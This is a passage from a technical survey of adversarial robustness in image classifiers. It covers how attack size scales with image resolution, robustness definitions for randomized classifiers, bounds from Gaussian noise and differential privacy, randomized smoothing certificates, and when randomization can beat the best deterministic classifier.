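λ = −ln(volume of the box) / n.

λ grew with n, so the volume shrank faster than the exponential rate that a constant positive λ would give. For VegSeed, λ rose from 0.80 on average at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96, so the typical side of the box fell from 0.45 to 0.05. λ rose from 0.82 to 2.27 for Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 for ResynthDB.

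The exact size of the rise is uncertain. Fitting a box in the 27,648 dimensions of a 96 × 96 image requires more images than any class contained, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made at least 30,000 per class by rotating, cropping and filtering the originals. That is barely more than the number of dimensions, and a box fitted to so few points tends to be too narrow in many directions. Still, localization was already clear at 32 × 32, where there were almost ten times as many images as dimensions.

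With λ at 2.91, the bound of Shafahi and colleagues becomes useful only when the mean squared change per colour value exceeds about 0.93. The largest possible value is 1, and the attacks in the study needed less than 0.001, so the theorem cannot explain why they succeeded. The boxes do not show that a robust classifier exists either, because Pal and colleagues also require the classes to be separated. The box around all the VegSeed images together had a λ of 2.31, so the classes may be close together within one small region.

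The second part of the study attacked 192 networks: four designs, each with ordinary training or one of three defences, at every resolution and on every dataset. The attack followed the gradient until the prediction became wrong. For the most robust network in each case, the next table gives the size of change that was enough to make it misclassify 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table converts the published mean squared changes into a typical change per colour value and an ℓ2 length.

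| Dataset | Change per value, 64 × 64 | Change per value, 400 × 400 | ℓ2 length, 64 × 64 | ℓ2 length, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6/255 | 1.7/255 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 4.5/255 | 1.9/255 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 2.2/255 | 0.4/255 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measure the mean squared change needed to produce an adversarial example, which fell by a factor of 6 to more than 20 on the larger images. The ℓ2 length of the change rose, however, so someone who kept α fixed under ℓ2 would conclude that the larger images were safer. The change per value is the fairer comparison, because a change that looks the same is 6.25 times as long on a 400 × 400 image as on a 64 × 64 image. The lengths of the adversarial changes grew by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.7.

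### What remains unexplained

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from geometry, the distribution of real images or the networks. An older argument by Shafahi and colleagues helps narrow this down. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that every classifier of the original digits is vulnerable at a given ℓ2 radius if and only if every classifier of digits enlarged b times is vulnerable at b times that radius. The limit per pixel stays the same. Ordinary networks still became easier to fool on the enlarged digits, so this added vulnerability reflects their training rather than a limit on all classifiers.

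A similar argument works for real photographs. A classifier of 256 × 256 images could average each block of 4 × 4 pixels and pass the result to the network for 64 × 64 images. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so fooling this classifier takes at least as much change per value as fooling the smaller network. Apart from small differences in how the images were reduced, the best achievable robustness per pixel therefore cannot get worse as resolution rises. The networks in the study did get worse, so they must rely on fine detail that an attacker can alter with a small change per pixel. That detail may improve their accuracy, since the networks for larger images were usually more accurate before any attack.

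Salvatore and colleagues look for the explanation in the networks themselves, by studying the set of all inputs to which a network gives one label with a probability above 90%. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while the natural images of a class vary in only about 10 to 20. They argue that if the "cat" set extends in nearly every dimension, every picture of a dog must be close to it. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets, as this account predicts.

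The correlation does not show whether high dimension makes a network easy to fool or the reverse. Salvatore and colleagues found points in each set by starting from random noise and altering it until the network was confident. If a small change is enough, the resulting points are almost as scattered as the noise, so a high measured dimension is partly another sign that the network is easy to fool. Their simplified geometric model also underestimates the observed effect. It replaces the set with an ellipsoid and puts the typical distance from a random point at about 7 when the ellipsoid has full dimension, whereas an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 to a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74.

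## From deterministic to randomized classifiers

So far, h has given each input a single fixed label. A randomized classifier m gives each input x a probability distribution m(x) over the labels and draws its answer from that distribution. Some developers randomize, for example by adding noise to every image before classifying it, so that an attacker cannot predict exactly what the network will compute.

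The condition h(x′) ≠ h(x) is not a good test of robustness for a randomized classifier m. Suppose m labels a photograph "cat" with probability 90% and "dog" with probability 10%. Two independent draws differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%, even though the photograph is unchanged. The problem is worse over a whole ball, because the condition only has to hold for one x′ in it. If m makes a fresh draw for each of the huge number of images in the ball, at least one of the labels will almost certainly be "dog". The prediction-change risk would then be close to 100% even if the distribution m(x) were the same throughout every ball.

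It is too strict to compare the distributions instead of the answers and count x as a failure if m(x′) ≠ m(x) anywhere in the ball. In the earlier example of a threshold on the number line, if we add normal noise with standard deviation σ to the input before applying the threshold, the answer is 1 with probability Φ(x/σ). This probability rises with x, so every x′ other than x has a different distribution. All inputs therefore fail at every α above 0, even where the probability only changes from 99.99% to 99.98%.

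### A tolerance for changes in the distribution

Pinot and colleagues solved this in February 2019 with a third parameter, ε, which is the largest change in the distribution that does not count as a failure. It requires a distance d between distributions. A randomized classifier m is (α, ε, γ)-robust when

Pr over x ~ D ( there exists x′ in B(x, α) with d(m(x′), m(x)) > ε ) ≤ γ.

To apply the definition:

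1. Draw an input x from D and find its distribution m(x).
2. Look in the ball for a point x′ whose distribution is more than ε away from m(x).
3. If there is one, count x as a failure.
4. Check that the total probability of the failures is at most γ.

None of these steps draws an answer, so the 18% no longer appears.

Pinot and colleagues consider two choices of d. The first is the total variation distance, used earlier for input distributions and here for distributions over labels. The distance between a 90/10 distribution and a 70/30 one is 0.2. Total variation is also the smallest possible probability that two labels, one drawn from each distribution, differ when we can choose how the draws depend on each other. For two identical distributions it is 0, because a single random number can determine both labels.

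The second choice is the Rényi divergence of order λ, where λ is above 1. If P and Q give label i the probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ, it is

D_λ(P, Q) = 1/(λ − 1) × ln( sum over i of qᵢ × (pᵢ/qᵢ)^λ ).

For P = 90/10 and Q = 70/30, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 0.17, but swapping P and Q gives 0.37, so it is not a true distance. As the order λ grows, the divergence approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio pᵢ/qᵢ, which makes it sensitive to rare labels. If P gives a label a probability of 0.1% and Q gives it 0, the divergence is infinite, although the total variation may be only 0.001. Pinot and colleagues prove that a limit on the Rényi divergence implies a limit on total variation, but this example shows that the converse is false.

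The smallest valid γ now depends on ε as well as α. For the noisy threshold with σ = 0.1, normally distributed inputs, α = 0.1 and total variation as the distance:

| ε | Smallest valid γ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 25.9% |
| 0.1 | 17.5% |
| 0.3 | 9.8% |
| 0.383 or more | 0 |

The same threshold without noise has a γ of 8.0%. The noise can therefore seem to make the classifier much less robust or perfectly robust, depending on ε.

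### Recovering (α, γ)-robustness

For a deterministic classifier h, m(x) is a point mass, with all its probability on the label h(x). Let d be the 0-or-1 distance, which is 0 if two distributions are equal and 1 if they are not. Two point masses are equal exactly when they sit on the same label, so

d(m(x′), m(x)) = 1 if h(x′) ≠ h(x), and 0 otherwise.

For 0 ≤ ε < 1, the distance exceeds ε exactly when h(x′) ≠ h(x). The same inputs therefore fail under both definitions, so h is (α, ε, γ)-robust if and only if it is (α, γ)-robust. The equivalence does not hold at ε = 1, because no distance can exceed 1 and so every classifier is (α, 1, γ)-robust.

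The other two choices of d give the same result. The total variation between point masses on different labels is 1, and their Rényi divergence is infinite.

### The link to differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much the output of a randomized computation reveals about any one record in a database. If two databases differ in one record, the distributions of the output must be close. Rényi differential privacy measures closeness with the Rényi divergence. In the general form that Pinot and colleagues use in their June 2019 note, it requires

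D_λ(m(x), m(x′)) ≤ ε for all x and x′ within distance α of each other.

This is nearly the robustness condition with d = D_λ and γ = 0. They state that the two are equivalent if the privacy condition holds "almost surely", meaning that the inputs x where it fails have total probability zero under D.

The words "almost surely" are needed because privacy has to hold for every possible database, including very unusual ones, and its definition contains no distribution D. A classifier that is private in this sense is therefore robust with γ = 0 under every D. The converse is weaker. If D consists of five numbers, robustness with γ = 0 limits only what happens in the balls around those five. (There is also a small gap in the stated equivalence. Privacy covers both orders of x and x′, whereas the robustness definition covers only one, and the Rényi divergence is not symmetric.)

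The connection itself is older than the note. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treat a single image as the database and its pixels as the records. Their method, PixelDP, adds noise inside a network so that, for any two images within the permitted distance and any set S of outputs,

Pr( output for x is in S ) ≤ e^ε × Pr( output for x′ is in S ) + δ,

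where δ is a small allowance. The outputs are scores between 0 and 1, one for each label. PixelDP runs the network many times with fresh noise, averages the scores and chooses the label with the highest average.

The inequality also applies to the average scores. If the leading label has an average of s₁ and the runner-up has s₂, an attacker can lower the first to (s₁ − δ)/e^ε at worst and raise the second to e^ε × s₂ + δ at most. The label therefore cannot change if

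s₁ > e^(2ε) × s₂ + (1 + e^ε) × δ.

For example, let ε be 0.5 and the two averages be 0.75 and 0.25. With δ = 0, the right-hand side is 0.68 and the image gets a certificate. With δ = 0.05, the right-hand side rises to 0.81 and the test fails.

Lecuyer and colleagues stress that this use of differential privacy is completely different from protecting the people in a training set. The June note suggests that the same tools can provide both privacy and robustness in applications that need both, such as image or voice classification. This is true if the private information is in the input, but adding noise to an input doesn't hide the photographs the network was trained on.

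### Adding Gaussian noise

The simplest way to meet the generalized definition is to add normal noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the input and then apply an ordinary classifier h:

m(x) = the distribution of h(x + z), where z is the noise.

We can bound the change in m by comparing the distributions of the noisy inputs x + z and x′ + z. The probability of any set of labels is the probability of the set of noisy inputs to which h gives one of those labels. The distributions over labels therefore differ by no more than the distributions over noisy inputs. This is a case of the data processing inequality, which also holds for the Rényi divergence. The inequality holds for any h, so the resulting bounds apply to any network.

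Let r be the ℓ2 distance between x and x′. The two noisy inputs have normal distributions of the same shape around different centres. The first has the higher density on its own side of the hyperplane halfway between the centres. It falls on that side with probability Φ(r/2σ), and the second does so with probability 1 − Φ(r/2σ). The difference is the total variation distance, so for any r up to α,

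total variation ≤ 2Φ(α/2σ) − 1.

The noisy threshold on the number line attains this bound. With σ = 0.25, moving the input from −0.25 to 0.25 raises the probability of answering 1 from 0.16 to 0.84, a change of 0.68.

For the Rényi divergence, only the direction from x to x′ matters, so one can put the centres at 0 and r on a line. Let p and q be the two densities. The sum in the definition becomes the integral of p^λ × q^(1−λ), and apart from the factor −1/(2σ²), the exponent is

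λz² + (1 − λ)(z − r)² = (z − (1 − λ)r)² − λ(λ − 1)r².

The squared term on the right belongs to another normal density, which integrates to 1. The integral is therefore e^(λ(λ−1)r²/(2σ²)). Taking the logarithm and dividing by λ − 1 gives λr²/(2σ²), so

Rényi divergence of order λ ≤ λα²/(2σ²).

In their 2021 paper, Pinot and colleagues print σ in place of σ² in the introduction and in the statement of the theorem, although their proof has σ². The printed version cannot be right, because it would change if someone measured both α and σ in different units. It is also too optimistic when σ is below 1, as these values for α = 0.5 show:

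| σ | Total variation bound | Rényi bound, λ = 2 | Misprinted Rényi bound, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.68 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

These bounds hold for every input, so m meets the definition with γ = 0 for any D, and the weakness appears only in ε.

A limit on total variation also limits the loss of accuracy. If the probability of the correct label can fall by at most ε within the ball, then accuracy under attack is at least the original accuracy minus ε. When a share γ of inputs is exempt, the loss is at most γ + (1 − γ)ε, since that probability can fall by as much as 1 on the exempt inputs. With ε = 0, this equals the deterministic limit of γ.

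On CIFAR-10, the 2021 paper reported noisy networks with accuracy above 0.82 and a guaranteed accuracy of 0.45 against ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5. Pixel values ranged from −1 to 1, so this attack is equivalent to one of size 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee is close to what total variation gives by itself. In the February 2019 experiments, noise with σ = 0.5 gave an accuracy of 0.824, and subtracting the total variation distance of 0.383 leaves 0.44. The misprint therefore makes little difference to the guaranteed accuracy, even if it affected the original calculation.

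In the February paper, Pinot and colleagues also tested their networks with actual attacks. An attack on a noisy network has to average its gradients over many draws of the noise (expectation over transformation). They used 80 draws per step. Under projected gradient descent, the network with σ = 0.5 had an accuracy of 0.587, compared with 0.456 for an adversarially trained network. But their undefended network still had an accuracy of 0.384 under the same attack, whereas stronger attacks reduce such networks to about 0. The measured accuracies are therefore probably too high, and they warn that many more draws would weaken their results. The lower bound doesn't have this problem, because it covers every attack within the radius.

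Gaussian noise gives much weaker guarantees for ℓ∞ attacks. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74. Even with σ = 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1, the total variation bound is then 0.9995, which guarantees almost nothing.

### What ε hides

A small change in the distribution can still change the most likely label. If m(x) gives "cat" 51% and "dog" 49%, and an attacker reverses these figures, the total variation distance is 0.02, so the input counts as robust at ε = 0.05. Another input that moves from 99/1 to 80/20 counts as a failure, although "cat" remains by far the most likely label.

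In their 2021 paper, Pinot and colleagues show that the most likely label is safe if it leads the second by 2ε, because the first probability can fall by at most ε and the second can rise by at most ε. (To rule out a tie, the lead must be slightly larger.) For α = σ = 0.5, ε is 0.383, so with two labels the leading one needs a probability above 88.3%.

ε also ignores repeated attempts. Suppose that m answers correctly with probability 95% on the original input and 90% on the worst altered one. The shift is only 0.05, but an attacker who can submit the altered input ten times, with a fresh draw each time, gets at least one wrong answer with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. A deterministic classifier that is right about this input stays right however often the attacker submits it. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*,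 mention earlier work on attackers of this kind but study the average error over many inputs instead. Like γ, this average is a poor guide for a system that an attacker has to get past only once.

### Randomized smoothing

One can avoid drawing the answer altogether by always returning the most likely label. Randomized smoothing does this with Gaussian noise. It starts from any base classifier h and defines a new one,

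g(x) = the label that h is most likely to give to x + z.

The classifier g is deterministic because it outputs the most likely label of x, which is fixed for each x. The original definition of (α, γ)-robustness therefore applies to g without ε.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker must move x to change g(x). Let p₁ be the probability of the most likely label under noise and p₂ that of the second. Then g gives the same label to every point within an ℓ2 distance of less than

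R = (σ/2) × ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ).

With two labels this simplifies to σ × Φ⁻¹(p₁), and the proof has three steps:

1. Fix a change of length r. Among all base classifiers that give the leading label with probability p₁ at x, find the one for which this probability falls most.
2. This worst case has a flat boundary at right angles to the change. Its probability for the leading label falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − r/σ).
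3. The label stays the same as long as this is above 1/2, which means that r is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p₁).

For σ = 0.5 and p₁ = 90%, R is 0.64. To certify a radius of 0.5 with the same noise, p₁ must exceed 84.1%, which is lower than the 88.3% from the total variation argument. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius is possible if p₁ and p₂ are all that one knows about the base classifier.

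Smoothing does not always make a classifier more robust. If the base classifier has two labels and a flat boundary, g is identical to it, and R equals the distance to the boundary. In the threshold example with x = 0.7 and σ = 0.5, p₁ is Φ(1.4) and R is 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7. Smoothing this classifier leaves γ at 8.0% for α = 0.1.

Nobody can compute p₁ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from repeated draws and use a lower confidence limit. The number of draws therefore limits the radius they can certify. Even if all of 10,000 draws give the same label, the 95% lower confidence limit on p₁ is about 99.97%, which certifies a radius of only about 1.7 at σ = 0.5. Unlike the exact verifiers described earlier, smoothing has a small chance of giving a wrong certificate, but it works with a network of any size or design.

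In 2019 it was the only method that had produced certificates for full-size ImageNet photographs. Cohen and colleagues reported these results:

| ℓ2 radius | σ | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | γ at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 51% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 57% | 37% | 63% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 57% | 19% | 81% |
| 3 | 1 | 44% | 12% | 88% |

The last column is the upper bound described earlier, which is 1 minus certified accuracy. An attacker with a radius of 1 could change one pixel by 255 steps or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each.

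A program that estimates g with fresh noise on each run can still give different answers for the same image when the top two labels are nearly tied. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) removes this randomness by drawing the noise in advance. The program stores t draws, applies all of them to every input and returns the majority label. The paper proves that this general method can keep the performance of the original randomized classifier.

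### Whether randomization beats the best deterministic classifier

The dispute over whether randomization helps concerns corrupted-instance risk, which compares the classifier's answers with the true label of the original input. The question would be trivial for prediction-change risk, because a deterministic classifier that always gives the same answer already has a γ of 0.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, argued for randomized classifiers. They describe a game in which a defender chooses a classifier and an attacker chooses how to alter each input. The attacker incurs a penalty, either for each input altered or for the distance moved. They prove that for any deterministic classifier, some mixture does better. For each input, the mixture picks at random between the original classifier and a second one trained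 to resist the best attack on the first.

This result depends on the penalty. Suppose the attacker gains 1 for a certain error and loses 0.1 for altering an input, and the mixture uses the second classifier 5% of the time. An alteration that fools only the second classifier gains 0.05 on average, which is less than the penalty, so the attacker leaves the input unchanged. The defender therefore benefits from the second classifier without suffering from its weaknesses. Without a penalty, the attacker would exploit those weaknesses too. Pinot and colleagues acknowledge that in this case there may be a pair of deterministic choices that neither side has any reason to change. In their example with two normally distributed classes, the attacker moves every input towards the boundary and the defender has no way to counter this.

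They also built a mixture for CIFAR-10 from an adversarially trained network and a second network trained on examples that fool the first. The mixture's accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 was 0.55, compared with 0.42 for the adversarially trained network alone. The 0.55 may be too high, because such mixtures are hard to attack properly. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) reports that recent work had found existing methods for building these mixtures to be more vulnerable than their developers first claimed.

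With two labels and no penalty, randomization cannot beat the best deterministic classifier. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that for every randomized classifier m, some deterministic classifier has a risk no higher than m's. This deterministic classifier predicts label 1 whenever m gives that label a probability above some threshold t.

To see why a suitable t exists, suppose an input has true label 1 and an attacker can lower the probability of that label to 70% but no further. Then m is wrong under attack 30% of the time. The deterministic classifier fails on this input when t is above 0.7, which holds for 30% of thresholds between 0 and 1. The same reasoning works for the label 0. The deterministic risk averaged over all thresholds therefore equals the risk of m, so at least one threshold does at least as well as m. If m adds Gaussian noise, the resulting classifier is a version of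 randomized smoothing in which t need not be 1/2. If m picks a network at random, the result is a weighted vote of the networks.

This theorem assumes that the defender can use any of these threshold classifiers. Randomization can still help a defender who has only a limited set to choose from. Suppose that two networks are both vulnerable at x, but no single altered image fools both. The attacker always succeeds against either network alone, but only half the time if the defender chooses between them by coin toss. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that a mixture beats the best single classifier in the set only if there are enough cases of this kind. With two labels, a weighted vote would do at least as well, but it requires running every network instead of just one.

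With three or more labels, a randomized classifier can beat the best deterministic one. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five equally likely inputs, each from a different class. The inputs form a ring, and the ball around each one overlaps only the balls of its two neighbours.

A deterministic classifier can give each point in an overlap only one label, so it cannot be correct throughout the balls of two neighbours. Any three of the five inputs include two neighbours, so the classifier can be correct throughout at most two balls, and the lowest possible risk is 3/5. A randomized classifier can give each of the two labels a probability of 1/2 in every overlap. It is then correct with probability at least 1/2 throughout all five balls, so its risk is 1/2. No randomized classifier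 can do better, because the probabilities of the correct labels for two neighbours add up to at most 1 where their balls overlap.

The same method works for any finite set of labelled inputs. Finding the best deterministic classifier means choosing the most probable set of inputs that do not conflict, which is an integer program. The randomized version allows inputs to be chosen fractionally, which makes it a linear program and easier to solve. The 2025 paper constructs distributions for which the difference between the deterministic and randomized risks approaches 1/2.

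It also proves that randomization can help only if the overlaps contain at least one of three patterns. The first is a ring of more than three inputs, like the one in the example, and the second is a related pattern called an anti-hole. The third is a group of balls that overlap in pairs but share no common point. With three equally likely classes in this third pattern, the best deterministic risk is 2/3 and the best randomized risk is 1/2. Having one of these patterns doesn't guarantee that randomization helps. In a ring of four equally likely inputs, a deterministic classifier can protect two opposite inputs and reach a risk of 1/2, which is also the best randomized risk.

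All of these patterns require inputs from different classes to lie within 2α of each other. If none do, their α-balls don't overlap and the best deterministic risk is 0. CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are much more than 2α apart at the usual ℓ∞ radius. On those images, randomization can therefore improve on the classifiers that training finds, but not on the best deterministic one.
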